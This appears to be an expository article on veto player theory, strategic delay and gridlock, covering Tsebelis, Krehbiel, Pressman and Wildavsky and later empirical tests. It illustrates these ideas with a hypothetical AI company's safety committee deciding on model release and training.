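# Veto players, strategic delay and the persistence of the status quo

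## Consent, delay and what happens if nobody decides

Veto player theory, a branch of political science, studies how hard it is to change a policy when several people or bodies must all agree to the change. The theory of strategic delay, which developed in biology and economics, studies what happens when the parties to a decision can put it off and some of them gain by doing so. Both theories depend on the fact that a group that reaches no decision still gets an outcome, such as the old law staying in force or the project continuing. Whoever prefers that outcome has an advantage over everyone who wants something else, often without winning an argument or a vote.

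Suppose a company developing AI has a six-member safety committee that can act only if four members agree. Three members think the newest model is too dangerous, and three do not. If the company needs the committee's approval to release the model, the split keeps it off the market. If the model is still in training, and training continues unless the committee votes to stop it, the same split lets the work go ahead. The cautious members get their way only in the first case, even though nobody has changed their mind, because the two cases differ in what happens when the committee fails to decide.

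### Status quo and fallback outcome

The *status quo* is the policy or course of action in force when someone proposes a change. It can be an ongoing activity, such as a training run or a government's monthly borrowing to cover a deficit, even though the phrase suggests standing still. If nobody intervenes, the activity continues and its effects accumulate while the parties talk.

The *fallback outcome* is what happens if the parties reach no decision. Writers on bargaining often call it the reversion point. In a legislature it is usually the status quo, because a bill that fails leaves the old law standing. But the fallback outcome can differ from the status quo. Suppose the company will release its model on 1 March unless the committee objects before then. On 28 February the status quo is that the model is unreleased, but the fallback outcome is its release, so a three–three split on the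 committee would lead to the model being released.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995), the article that set out veto player theory, notes that "default solution" would be the more general term but uses "status quo" instead. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) does the same, arguing that the two usually coincide. It cites Herbert Doering's study of 541 bills in eighteen Western European countries, which found that parliament took a final vote between the finished bill and the existing law for 73 per cent of them. Using "status quo" does little harm when the subject is legislatures, but it is more likely to make readers picture the wrong outcome when the subject is deadlines or activities already under way.

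The party that prefers the fallback outcome is the *defender*, and the party that wants a decision to replace it is the *challenger*. These labels don't indicate which party is cautious or right. The cautious half of the committee are defenders when release needs a majority, but challengers when stopping the run needs a majority or when release happens automatically on a set date. The defender has the easier task, because the challenger must get every necessary consent while the decision still matters, and a single missing consent is enough to preserve the fallback.

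Tsebelis declined to say whether this bias is good, because he reasoned that the answer depends on whether one likes the status quo. Someone living under the French *ancien régime* would want a system that can change quickly, while someone whose civil rights the law already protects might prefer one that cannot. A veto is also useless to anyone who needs something done. Tsebelis found that complaint in Livy's history of Rome, where the tribunes, the officers of the common people, become objects of contempt because they hold only a veto while the other party holds the executive.

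### Who can stop a change

A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. Some veto players have a formal veto, which means that a written rule requires their agreement. A second legislative chamber has one if no bill can become law without its consent, and so does a company board if the bylaws require its vote. One can identify formal vetoes by reading the rules that apply to the decision in question. In Germany, for example, the upper chamber, the Bundesrat, has a veto over laws that concern the federal system but not over other laws, so the number of veto players depends on the subject of the bill.

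Other vetoes are practical. In the 1980s, Italy's governments contained five parties, although the Christian Democrats and the Socialists had a majority of seats between them. Tsebelis counted every party in a coalition as a veto player because even a small partner can resign, and then a government has to be formed again. One well-placed person can also hold a practical veto. Tsebelis's example is the chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, who blocked a nomination by the first President Bush and then President Clinton's policy on gays in the military. An adviser has this kind of veto if the person who formally decides will not overrule her.

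Practical vetoes vary in strength. A formal veto works whatever the others think of its holder, but the coalition partner's veto works only as long as the prime minister would rather keep the coalition than pass the bill. The adviser's works only as long as the decider cares more about her support than about the decision. Practical vetoes are also hard to see from outside. Tsebelis left most of them out when he compared whole countries, because they vary with the policy area, the balance of forces and even the personality of the office holder, and he expected these variations to cancel out over many issues and years. He added that anyone who studies a single case has to identify all the veto players in it. That requirement applies to a study of one company board or of a dispute among three government agencies.

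A *veto point* is a stage in a procedure at which someone can stop a proposal. Ellen Immergut, the political scientist who made the term influential, described a political decision in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) as a chain of agreements in different arenas, first the cabinet, then parliament, and in Switzerland possibly a referendum. An arena is a veto point only if the people in it could realistically overturn the previous arena's decision, so a formal vote is not enough. If the government's own party holds a secure and disciplined majority, parliament votes on the government's bills but is very unlikely to stop one. Without such a majority, the same parliament becomes a veto point. An election can therefore create or remove a veto point without any change to the rules.

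The difference between veto players and veto points matters most for groups that have no vote. To stop a health insurance bill, for example, a doctors' association has to find a stage at which a bloc of votes could overturn the government's decision, and then persuade the people who cast those votes. How strong the association looks depends a good deal on whether such a stage exists.

### Three ways a proposal dies

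Rejection is the visible way for someone with a veto to block a proposal, because everyone then knows who refused and what text they refused. The sponsor can come back with an amended proposal or hold the refuser to account.

A proposal can also fail without anyone voting against it, because the decision comes too late to matter. The three committee members who want the training run to continue do not have to defend it. They can ask for another round of tests or a lawyer's opinion, or say they have no free date before the end of the month. Once the run has finished, a vote can no longer stop it. *Strategic delay* means postponing a decision because the postponement itself serves the party that causes it. Outsiders can mistake it for care, since every one of these requests may also be sincere.

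Veto player theory does not explain why a change that everyone would accept can go unmade for years. It uses the parties' preferences and the rules of consent to identify the changes that every veto player would prefer to the status quo (the *winset*), but it does not model time. Tsebelis acknowledged this limit when he wrote, borrowing a thought from the political scientist V. O. Key, that change is impossible without the potential for it, but that the potential does not guarantee change. The explanation for the delay has to lie in what each party gains or loses by waiting another week and in what it believes about the others' patience, and one could know every veto in an organisation without knowing either.

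Who counts as a veto player can also depend on timing. The upper chambers in Britain and Austria can delay a bill, but the lower chamber can eventually overrule them, so Tsebelis classed both countries as having a single chamber. That is right if only a final refusal counts. But the power to delay a proposal is as good as a veto if the proposal will be worthless by the time the delay ends. If the training run ends in ten days, a committee member who can insist on a two-week review can block a proposal to stop it, even though she has no veto.

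Finally, the status quo can persist because nobody proposes a change. A potential sponsor who expects refusal or endless delay works on something else instead. A leader of Denmark's liberal party, whom Tsebelis quotes from work by Moshe Maor, said of his party's place in a coalition, "We could stop everything we did not like." He added that when the partners could not compromise, such a government had to avoid legislating in the areas where they disagreed. Sponsors who expect opposition may also change a proposal rather than drop it. After the French left won power in 1981, its opponents challenged most of its important measures before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French laws. The parliamentary majority began copying language from the Council's earlier rulings into its bills, hoping to leave the court nothing to strike down.

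A count of refusals will understate how much a veto blocks, perhaps badly, because proposals that nobody makes appear on no agenda and in no voting record. A committee may never reject anything because its members agree, or because some of them have given up proposing changes.

### Where the ideas come from

The idea that requiring more than one body to consent protects against bad change is much older than veto player theory. Montesquieu wanted a legislature in two parts, each able to reject the other's measures. James Madison argued in the *Federalist* papers that the more two chambers differed, the less likely they were to combine for sinister ends.

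The modern vocabulary dates from the 1990s, when Immergut asked why some Western European governments had introduced national health insurance and curbed doctors' fees over the profession's protests, while others had failed. Doctors throughout the region held a legal monopoly on medical practice and were reputed to be able to stop any health policy they disliked. Immergut looked for the answer in the political systems of Switzerland, France and Sweden, and argued that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies." Most scholars had looked instead at the profession's licences, scarcity and capacity to strike.

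Tsebelis wanted a common measure for political systems, which his colleagues compared only in pairs, presidential with parliamentary or two-party with multi-party. These pairs gave no good way to compare the United States, which has a president, two chambers and two weak parties, with Denmark, which has a parliamentary government, one chamber and many strong parties. In any country, however, one can ask who must agree to a change and how far apart their positions are, and his 1995 article based its comparison on these questions. His 2002 book extended the approach to referendums, courts and the European Union, and gave a larger role to the *agenda setter*, the player who chooses which proposal the others accept or reject.

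The study of waiting began with research on animal conflict. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) describes how George Price, an outsider to mainstream biology, sent *Nature* a manuscript in 1970 on why animals in conflict so often hold back from dangerous fighting. John Maynard Smith, an aircraft engineer turned biologist, thought it far too long for the journal but saw how good it was. He spent the next three months in Chicago working out the mathematics of several contests, including the war of attrition.

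Maynard Smith's fullest early treatment of the war of attrition was *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), which analysed contests settled without physical contact. The animal that continues longer wins, and both use up time and energy. He called these contests "displays", but "war of attrition" became the usual name. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) credit the original formulation to his paper.

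Economists then applied the model to politics. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why governments run large deficits for years when everyone can see that the deficits must end. In their account, the parties agree that taxes must rise or spending must fall, but disagree about who will bear the burden. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in and take the larger share. Alesina and Drazen found it unconvincing that governments irrationally wait until things get really bad, since anyone could foresee the deterioration and this explanation would require the countries that delay to be more irrational than the rest.

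A textbook case of delay is France after the First World War. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed to raise the income tax by 20 per cent across the board. The Conservatives preferred higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor. The Socialists wanted a levy on capital and a more progressive income tax. Both opposed the minister's plan, but neither could pass its own. The status quo was a deficit, and eighteen months of complete fiscal inaction made it worse. Inflation rose sharply and capital left the country.

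In both the animal contest and the French one, waiting hurts each side, and Maynard Smith assumed that it hurts both sides equally. In many disputes, it hurts one side much more. The three committee members who want the training run to continue lose almost nothing from another week of discussion, while the other three lose one of the few weeks in which stopping the run would still make a difference.

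## How each added veto narrows what can pass

Suppose a company's rules require a certain number of weeks of safety testing before it releases a new model. Several people must consent to any change in the rule, and each has a number of weeks that he or she would like best, called an *ideal point*. Veto player theory uses a spatial model, which assumes that people judge a proposal only by its distance from their ideal point. A player with ideal point *i* accepts a proposal *x* over the status quo *q* when *x* is nearer to *i* than *q* is:

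|x − i| < |q − i|

If the options run from 0 to 10 weeks and the present rule requires 2, a player who would like 5 weeks accepts anything above 2 and below 8, because all of those options are closer to her ideal than the present rule is. More generally, a player whose ideal *i* is above the present rule *q* accepts everything between *q* and 2*i* − *q*, the point equally far from *i* on the other side. For a player who would like 8 weeks, that point is 14, which is beyond the available options, so he accepts anything above 2, up to the maximum of 10.

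If both veto players must agree, a proposal has to lie in both of their ranges. The overlap, called the winset, runs from 2 to 8 here. The effect of a third veto depends on who holds it.

| Ideal points of the veto players | What they can agree on | Unanimity core |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 2 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| 5, 8 and 6 | 2 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| 5, 8 and 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 8 |
| 5, 8 and 1 | nothing | 1 to 8 |

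The player at 6 accepts anything from 2 to 10, which includes everything the other two could already agree on. The player at 3 wants slightly more testing than the rule requires, but would rather keep 2 weeks than go beyond 4. The player at 1 wants less testing while the others want more, so any change makes somebody worse off.

An extra veto cannot enlarge the winset. If three players all prefer a policy to the status quo, any two of them do too, so the winset for three lies inside the winset for two. Tsebelis made this the first proposition of his theory. He wrote cautiously that the winset "does not increase" as the number of players who must agree rises, since it may well stay the same.

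He used the size of the winset to measure how easily a policy can change, because a large winset gives a sponsor more proposals to choose from and a better chance that one of them also satisfies an outside constraint, such as a budget or a treaty. A small winset rules out large changes, and may rule out small changes too if making any change takes effort. With the player at 3 in the group, the best available proposal brings her one week closer to her ideal. If rewriting the rule is more trouble to her than a one-week gain is worth, the rule stays at 2, even though the winset is not empty.

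The exact upper limits assume that players mind a week too many as much as a week too few. If the player at 5 minds each surplus week twice as much as each missing one, the highest proposal she accepts is 6.5 rather than 8. Tsebelis acknowledged that real legislators may care whether a budget is above or below their ideal, but kept the symmetrical assumption for simplicity.

### The unanimity core and the absorption rule

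The last column of the table shows the *unanimity core*, the set of policies that cannot change without making some veto player worse off. On a line, the core runs between the two outermost ideal points. If the rule already required 6 weeks, the player at 5 would refuse any increase and the player at 8 would refuse any reduction, so the rule would stay at 6. A 2-week rule lies outside their core, and both players would gain from raising it. Adding the player at 1 extends the core to include 2.

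The winset depends on where the status quo happens to be, but the core depends only on the players. It therefore gives a way to tell which vetoes matter in general. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, states the answer as the *absorption rule*: a veto player whose ideal point lies inside the unanimity core of the others adds no constraint, wherever the status quo is. The others have "absorbed" that player. (The article calls the core the Pareto set, which amounts to the same thing in this model.)

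To prove this, suppose that the players at 5 and 8 both prefer a proposal of 4 weeks to the present 2. The players who prefer 4 are those with ideal points above 3, the halfway point between 2 and 4. Since 5 and 8 are both above 3, so is everyone between them, and they prefer 4 too. The same argument works with more issues, but a line or plane halfway between the two policies replaces the halfway point.

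Even a veto that is not absorbed can have no effect in a particular case. If the rule requires 2 weeks, giving a veto to someone who wants 9 changes nothing, because the player who wants 5 is still the hardest to satisfy. But if the rule required 8.5 weeks, the new player would block the reduction that the other two want.

Absorption explains why counting vetoes can mislead. Ten veto players with ideal points between 5 and 6 can replace a rule at 2 with any rule between 2 and 8, but two players at 1 and 9 cannot move it at all. Distance matters more than number here because the two players' core covers eight weeks of the scale, while the ten players' core covers only one. Tsebelis concluded that analysts should consider veto players' relative locations as well as their number, because some players may absorb a large proportion of the others.

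The French presidency has gained and lost importance as a veto player. The president can refuse to sign government ordinances but cannot veto ordinary laws. This difference hardly matters when he belongs to the parliamentary majority, which then absorbs him as a veto player. When President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority introduced the same measures in parliament as bills, which he could not veto.

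The theory predicts stability more firmly than it predicts change. When there are many veto players with widely differing preferences, large changes are impossible across a wide range of policies. A single veto player can change policy but will keep the present rule if she likes it. Tsebelis therefore described his conditions as sufficient but not necessary for a stable policy.

### Two issues at once

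Most proposals involve more than one issue, and the additional issues can make agreement possible. Suppose a legislature sets a defence budget and a social security budget, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and both now stand at 5. Anna wants to cut defence to 3 and Ben wants to raise it to 7, so they are deadlocked on defence alone, but both want to raise social security to 8.

On a graph with one budget on each axis, the proposals that Anna accepts fill a circle centred on her ideal point, with the status quo on its edge. The winset is the area where her circle overlaps with Ben's. Leaving defence at 5 and raising social security to 8 falls inside both circles, because it puts Anna and Ben each 2 units from their ideal points instead of about 3.6.

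If Clara, who wants 5 for defence and 2 for social security, also has a veto, the unanimity core becomes the triangle formed by the three players' ideal points. The present budgets lie inside it, so no change can satisfy all three. Adding a fourth player who wanted 5 and 6 would make no difference, because that ideal point is also inside the triangle.

With two issues and two veto players, the only policies that cannot be changed are those on the straight line between the players' ideal points. From any other policy, both players would accept at least a small change. Someone who considers one issue at a time may therefore overlook a bargain across issues, though the players can make such a bargain only if they can decide on both issues together. If there is a third veto player whose ideal point is not in line with the other two, a whole area of policies cannot be changed.

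Replacing a veto player may also have no effect. If Clara's successor wants 6 for defence and 1 for social security, the triangle changes shape but still contains the present budgets. A successor who wanted 5 and 7 would make it possible to change them. Tsebelis drew a similar case to show why a new office holder may bring no new policy while another veto player blocks it.

### When the veto player is a group

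A veto player can be a group, such as a parliament, a party or a board, that decides by its own rule. For example, a board's five members might want 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 weeks of testing, and be able to change the current two-week rule by a simple majority. Anything between 2 and 8 weeks can pass, because the members who want 5, 7 and 9 weeks all prefer it to two weeks. The board therefore acts like a single player who wants 5 weeks, as its middle member does.

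That result holds as long as any three members can pass a policy together. If the members at 3, 5 and 7 form a fixed coalition and agree never to rely on outside votes, each of them becomes a veto player, and the range shrinks to 2–4. A fixed coalition of the members at 1, 3 and 5 could pass nothing. Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain why a parliament with shifting majorities can change policy more easily than one where the same coalition always governs.

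In the European Union, every government in practice had a veto in the Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. This replaced many individual veto players with one collective player. The Union then passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. The timing fits the theory, but governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted the legislation more than before.

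With two or more issues, a group often has no middle member. Different majorities may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Political scientists address this with the *yolk*, a small region near the centre of the group. It depends on the lines that divide the members so that those on either side, together with any on the line, form a majority. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all these lines. If its radius is *r* and the status quo is a distance *d* from its centre, everything a majority prefers to the status quo lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre.

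For an individual, *r* is zero, so the limit *d* + 2*r* is just *d*. For a group with *d* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, the limit is 4. Tsebelis calls the similarity of members' positions *cohesion*, and argues that less cohesive groups leave more room for change because different majorities can form within them. His example is American health care. If the House, the Senate and the president were three individuals whose core contained the existing policy, nothing could pass. Because the two chambers are groups, small changes may still be possible. He offers this as one reason why President Clinton's ambitious plan failed while modest measures later succeeded. The formula only partly supports his argument, because raising the outer limit allows a larger winset but does not guarantee one.

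### Supermajorities and the gridlock interval

Requiring more than a simple majority makes change harder and reverses the effect of cohesion. Suppose the five-member board now needs four votes. To raise the requirement from 2 weeks, a sponsor needs the vote of the member at 3, so nothing above 4 can pass. If the requirement were already 4 weeks, no change could pass, because three members would want more and two would want less.

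If the five members instead had ideal points of 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, the fourth vote for an increase would come from the member at 4.5, and the board could raise the two-week rule to anything below 7 weeks. A large majority is easier to assemble when members agree, whereas a simple majority can often form without those who disagree.

A rule can require a supermajority in practice without mentioning one. If a measure needs the votes of half the full membership and a share *a* of the members stay away, it needs ½ ÷ (1 − *a*) of those who vote. That is two thirds when a quarter of the members are absent, and unanimity when half are. According to Tsebelis, absences sometimes prevented the European Parliament from proposing amendments that most of the members present wanted, so its leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays and made attendance a priority.

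Small committees have the same problem. If a six-member committee needs four votes and two members are away, each of the remaining four can block a decision. A member who always votes no has a similar effect, because all four votes must then come from the others.

The best-known application of supermajorities is to the US Congress. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one needed to end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate, or to override a presidential veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. In his model, as an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes it, the middle legislator first proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. Ending debate then takes a three-fifths vote, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with two thirds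 of the votes.

The *gridlock interval* is the range of policies that these rules make impossible to change. Congress can be simplified to one chamber of 100 members, spaced evenly along a line at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. Under simple majority rule, with no president, only policies between 5.0 and 5.1 would be stuck.

If ending debate requires 60 votes, a sponsor who wants to move policy to the right needs the 60 members furthest to the right, the most reluctant of whom is at 4.1. Moving policy to the left requires the 60 members furthest to the left, the most reluctant of whom is at 6.0. Any existing policy between 4.1 and 6.0 is therefore stuck, even before the president becomes involved.

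A president at 5 does not widen the gridlock interval, because her position lies between those of the two members who can sustain a filibuster. A president at 9 will veto moves to the left when the existing policy is between 6.0 and 9. Overriding her takes 67 votes, and the most reluctant member needed is at 6.7, so the gridlock interval grows to 4.1–6.7. With a president at 1, the interval would be 3.4–6.0.

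Suppose a right-wing party holds the 55 seats furthest to the right. That party controls both branches if the president is at 9, and control is divided if the president is at 1. The gridlock interval is 2.6 units wide in both cases, although it covers different policies. This reasoning underlies Krehbiel's claim that divided government has little effect on how much Congress passes, and that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both branches. It also explains why the bills that pass usually have support from both parties.

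Policies just outside the interval can move only a little. If the existing policy is at 3.8, the member at 4.1 will accept nothing beyond 4.4, even though the middle of the chamber is slightly above 5. A policy at 3 can move to the middle. Large changes are therefore most likely when an existing policy has become far from what most members want.

### Chains of clearances

Another way to calculate the effect of added vetoes uses probabilities and ignores positions. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) studied how a federal agency's economic development programme fell short of expectations in Oakland, California. They compared carrying out such a programme to obtaining a series of clearances, each of which somebody could refuse. If the clearances are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of obtaining all *n* is *p*ⁿ.

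A proposal that needs three clearances, each with an 80 per cent chance of being granted, has a 51 per cent chance of success (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If it needs six, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Even at 95 per cent per step, a proposal that needs fourteen clearances is more likely to fail than to succeed. This reasoning led to the book's paradox that it seems surprising for any federal programme to work at all.

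The calculation has no equivalent of absorption, because every further clearance lowers the odds unless it is certain. This is because it treats the clearances as independent, but officials often approve or refuse for the same reasons. Suppose six officials each approve 80 per cent of proposals. If they always agree with one another, the chance of getting all six approvals is 80 per cent. If their refusals overlap as little as possible, every proposal could meet at least one refusal, and the chance would be zero. Each official's approval rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of getting through all six.

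Elinor Bowen challenged the calculation in 1982 by dropping the assumption of independence, which makes success look much more likely. It also brings in things that sponsors actually do. A few invented figures, all starting from six clearances at 80 per cent each, give an idea of how much they could help:

- **Trying again.** If a sponsor can return once after each refusal, with the same chance as before, each clearance becomes 96 per cent likely. The chance of obtaining all six rises from 26 to 78 per cent.
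- **Building momentum.** If the first official's approval makes each later one 95 per cent likely to follow, the overall chance is 62 per cent.
- **Bundling.** If the sponsor can turn six separate clearances into two joint decisions, each with an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance is 64 per cent.

Sponsors can also cut a proposal down so that it needs fewer approvals or offends fewer people, but the version that passes may be worth less to them.

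A second attempt at approval is rarely as promising as the first, so the gains from repeated attempts don't simply add up. An official who refused because she was busy may approve next month, but one who refused on principle will probably refuse again. If officials' approvals are strongly correlated because they share the same views, those views will also make their refusals hard to reverse. Each new attempt also takes time, which a sponsor facing a deadline may not have.

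Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed the original model and Bowen's changes. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out policies. The figure of 26 per cent therefore illustrates how quickly independent risks multiply, but it is not a reliable forecast for a real proposal with six approvals.

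In a chain of clearances, the proposal is fixed and each approval is a matter of chance, whereas in the spatial model the sponsor knows what every veto player wants and can choose a proposal they will all accept. If six veto players have similar preferences, a well-informed sponsor can be certain of all six approvals, while a badly informed one may fail at the first. Real sponsors usually have partial information, so an added veto can hurt them both by narrowing what could pass and by adding one more person whose wishes they might misjudge.

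### Side payments, time and hidden preferences

The spatial model assumes that nobody accepts a policy they like less than the status quo. Under that assumption, the players at 1, 5 and 8 could not change the two-week rule. In practice, a veto player may accept a worse policy in return for something else. Raising the rule to four weeks would move the player at 1 two weeks further from his ideal and the other two each two weeks closer to theirs. If a week matters equally to all three, the other two together gain twice as much as he loses, so they could compensate him and still be better off, perhaps by offering extra staff or support for one of his projects.

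Tsebelis excluded such deals. He accepted that they happen, but argued that once promises on other issues count, almost any outcome becomes acceptable and systematic analysis becomes impossible. An empty winset therefore shows only that a proposal cannot pass on its own merits. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) examined how supporters of ten pieces of environmental legislation spread gains and losses by coupling a measure with other legislation, phasing it in gradually, or manipulating uncertainty about its effects.

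The model also leaves out time, so it cannot show how soon the players at 5 and 8 will agree, or on what length between 2 and 8 weeks. The outcome depends partly on who sets the agenda. If neither player can impose a final offer, one may insist on 5 weeks and the other on nearly 8, while the rule stays at 2. A larger winset allows more possible agreements, but it also gives the players more to fight over.

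Finally, veto players may hide what they want, because seeming more reluctant than they are can get them a better proposal. The player at 5 would accept almost 8 weeks, and if the player at 8 knows this, he can propose just under 8. If she convinces him that her ideal is 3.5, he will believe that she would refuse anything above 5, and he will propose at most about 5 weeks, which is her true ideal. If both players exaggerate their reluctance, they may fail to agree even though the winset is large.

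Hidden preferences are a problem for researchers as well. In a critical review of the field, Ganghof (2003) notes that veto player explanations are plausible from the start, since people with veto power can be expected to block what goes against their interests. For the same reason, researchers can easily explain any failed proposal afterwards by supposing that someone with a veto disliked it. To test the theory, they need evidence of what the veto players wanted besides the proposals they blocked.

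## What the record shows about vetoes and change

Researchers who test veto player theory usually place the parties in a government on a left–right scale, using experts' judgements or election manifestos, and measure the distance between the two parties furthest apart. On a single scale, this *ideological range* is the width of the unanimity core. The theory predicts that governments with a wide range will change policy less than those with a narrow one.

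### Counting laws and reforms

The best-known test is Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He used a database and an encyclopedia of labour law to identify 75 significant laws on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. He expected fewer laws from governments with a wide ideological range, and more from governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The evidence supported all three expectations.

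The effect of ideological range was small, however. According to Ganghof, the most diverse government passed about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. The relationship would not have been statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which had been in office for a very long time.

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) used far more data. Research assistants read over 1,000 country reports, mostly from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm. They recorded about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy, covering thirteen countries over twenty years from the mid-1980s. They counted only specific measures, such as a new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit, and left out vague reports that a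 government had started to fight unemployment. Governments introduced just under 18 measures a year on average.

When Angelova and colleagues analysed all governments together, they found no detectable effect of ideological range. They then separated out *minimal winning cabinets*, governments that hold a majority but would lose it if any party left. The table gives their estimates, with the other factors held constant. One unit of range is slightly less than the average distance between the outermost parties in a government.

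| Difference between governments | Change in reform measures per year | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A year of recession | +3.4 | +1.1 to +5.7 |
| One unit further from existing policy | +1.9 | +0.7 to +3.1 |
| One more unit of range, minimal winning cabinets | −1.7 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| One more unit of range, other cabinets | +0.5 | −0.7 to +1.7 |

Among minimal winning cabinets, those with a very wide ideological range introduced about 5.6 fewer measures a year than those with none (32 per cent of the average). In a similar comparison, cabinets far from existing policy introduced 4.4 more measures a year than those close to it (25 per cent). Angelova and colleagues used the average position of the previous four years' governments to represent existing policy, because nobody can place a whole body of law on a left–right scale. They warn against judging either explanation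 better than the other, because distance from existing policy measures the demand for change, while ideological range measures an obstacle to it.

Tsebelis had found the same pattern in his study of labour laws. The effect of ideological range was in the predicted direction for every type of cabinet, but was statistically significant only for minimal winning ones. He had few cabinets of the other types, so the pattern could have been due to chance in a small sample. The larger study makes this less likely, although the two studies overlap in countries and years.

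We can learn little about constitutions from either result. Angelova and colleagues compared governments within the same country, which removes the influence of anything that seldom changes, such as a powerful president or second chamber, so their finding is about coalition parties. Their statistical model also leaves most of the variation unexplained. On a scale from 0 to 1, its fit was 0.30 with recessions and distance from existing policy, and 0.31 after they added ideological range and its interaction with cabinet type.

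Other studies of law-making have produced mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) examined unemployment insurance and employment protection in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000. It found that ministers of the left and right changed policy in the direction their parties wanted only when the veto players were fairly close together, which fits the theory. Angelova and colleagues also describe two less favourable tests. Conley and Bekafigo found that ideological range had only a marginal negative effect on the number of significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann found no support for the theory in the ratification of 52 labour conventions by 17 industrialised democracies.

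Counting laws may be part of the difficulty. The theory predicts how far policy can move, but by a count of laws, a country that transforms an industry with one law looks more stable than one that passes ten minor laws. Bauer, Häge and Schneider (2004), in *Political and Societal Veto Players in Regulatory Reform*, tried to measure how far policy moved. They scored the telephone industries of 21 countries between 1980 and 2000 on four questions, such as how much of the national operator the state had sold and whether competitors could offer long-distance calls. The simple veto player model did not explain which countries changed policy the most. A version that distinguished "collective" from "competitive" veto players did much better.

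Ganghof had already questioned this distinction in the work of Markus Crepaz. Crepaz coded a pivotal opposition party in Denmark's parliament as consensual and one in Australia's Senate as competitive, without giving a reason. Researchers have built many indices of vetoes, which include from two to ten types of veto player and rank countries differently. There are so many that at least one is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

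### Who holds a veto, and what do they want?

The results for minimal winning cabinets make sense if Tsebelis counted the wrong parties in other types of cabinet. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats. If two parties with 30 and 25 seats govern together, each can defeat a bill by voting against it. If a party with 10 seats joins them, the original two can still pass bills without it. If the party with 30 seats governs alone, it needs at least 21 votes from the opposition to pass a bill.

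Tsebelis counted every governing party in each of these cases, and no opposition party. He included surplus partners because they can still resign and because he assumed that the government had some reason to invite them in. Kaare Strøm, another political scientist, replied that a small surplus party with extreme views has little to gain by resigning. It would lose its ministries while the government kept its majority, so its partners need not take its threats to resign seriously.

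Tsebelis argued that minority governments can pass laws because they usually sit near the political centre and can look for votes on either side. He assumed that parties care only about policy, so an opposition party should accept any proposal it prefers to the existing law. Ganghof objected that opposition parties also care about elections, and that voters may give the government credit for whatever passes. He and Thomas Bräuninger therefore proposed the *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a party will accept, divided by the distance between that ideal point and the status quo.

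Suppose the law requires 2 weeks of safety testing, the government wants 4, and the opposition party whose votes it needs wants 8. If the opposition's sacrifice ratio is 1, as Tsebelis assumed, it accepts anything less than 6 weeks from its ideal, so the government can propose 4 weeks and get it. If the ratio is 0.6, the opposition accepts nothing more than 3.6 weeks from its ideal, so the government has to offer 4.4. A junior coalition partner that wants to stay in office might have a ratio above 1 and accept a law it likes slightly less than the present one.

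Some evidence supports counting opposition parties as veto players. Angelova and colleagues report that Curini and Zucchini made the veto player model perform considerably better for minority governments by including the opposition parties that supported the cabinet.

If researchers can add veto players whenever a government retreats, they can explain every retreat by a veto. Giuliano Bonoli, for example, found that a powerful British government had made concessions on pension reform, and explained them by dividing the executive into separate players. Ganghof pointed out that ministers may simply have learned more about how much the reform would hurt them.

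Germany's Constitutional Court became an important veto player in tax policy, although Tsebelis expected the absorption rule to cover most constitutional judges because the parties that appoint them choose people with acceptable views. The court had this role because its judges and the parties often disagreed about taxes, even though both believed in taxing different kinds of income equally. The parties also had to consider budgets, elections and economic efficiency, and almost always ended up wanting unequal taxes. The judges had to find a legally defensible rule and often had no such reason to compromise.

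Preferences can also change during the period under study. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries came under pressure to follow. Hallerberg and Basinger found that these countries cut their rates less when more than one veto player had to agree. The Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made large cuts for companies and high earners, although they did not favour such cuts in principle. Ganghof attributes this to a change in finance ministers' beliefs about which tax rates would serve their aims. If so, other veto players had probably changed their minds too, and the number of veto players should have mattered little. In Australia, the cuts passed even though the Senate could have vetoed them.

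Because of these problems, Ganghof doubts that Tsebelis's labour law study could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis placed parties on a general left–right scale, using expert ratings that did not change over time. If the predicted effect had not appeared, readers would probably have blamed the ratings. Ganghof thinks the theory may be better understood as a framework that is testable only once a researcher adds assumptions about what particular players want. The newer studies have better data, but they still rely on general party positions rather than each party's view of each reform.

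### Agreement in Antarctica

In bodies that decide by consensus, every member has a veto. For example, states that cannot agree on who owns Antarctica, or whether anyone does, have governed it by consensus for more than sixty years.

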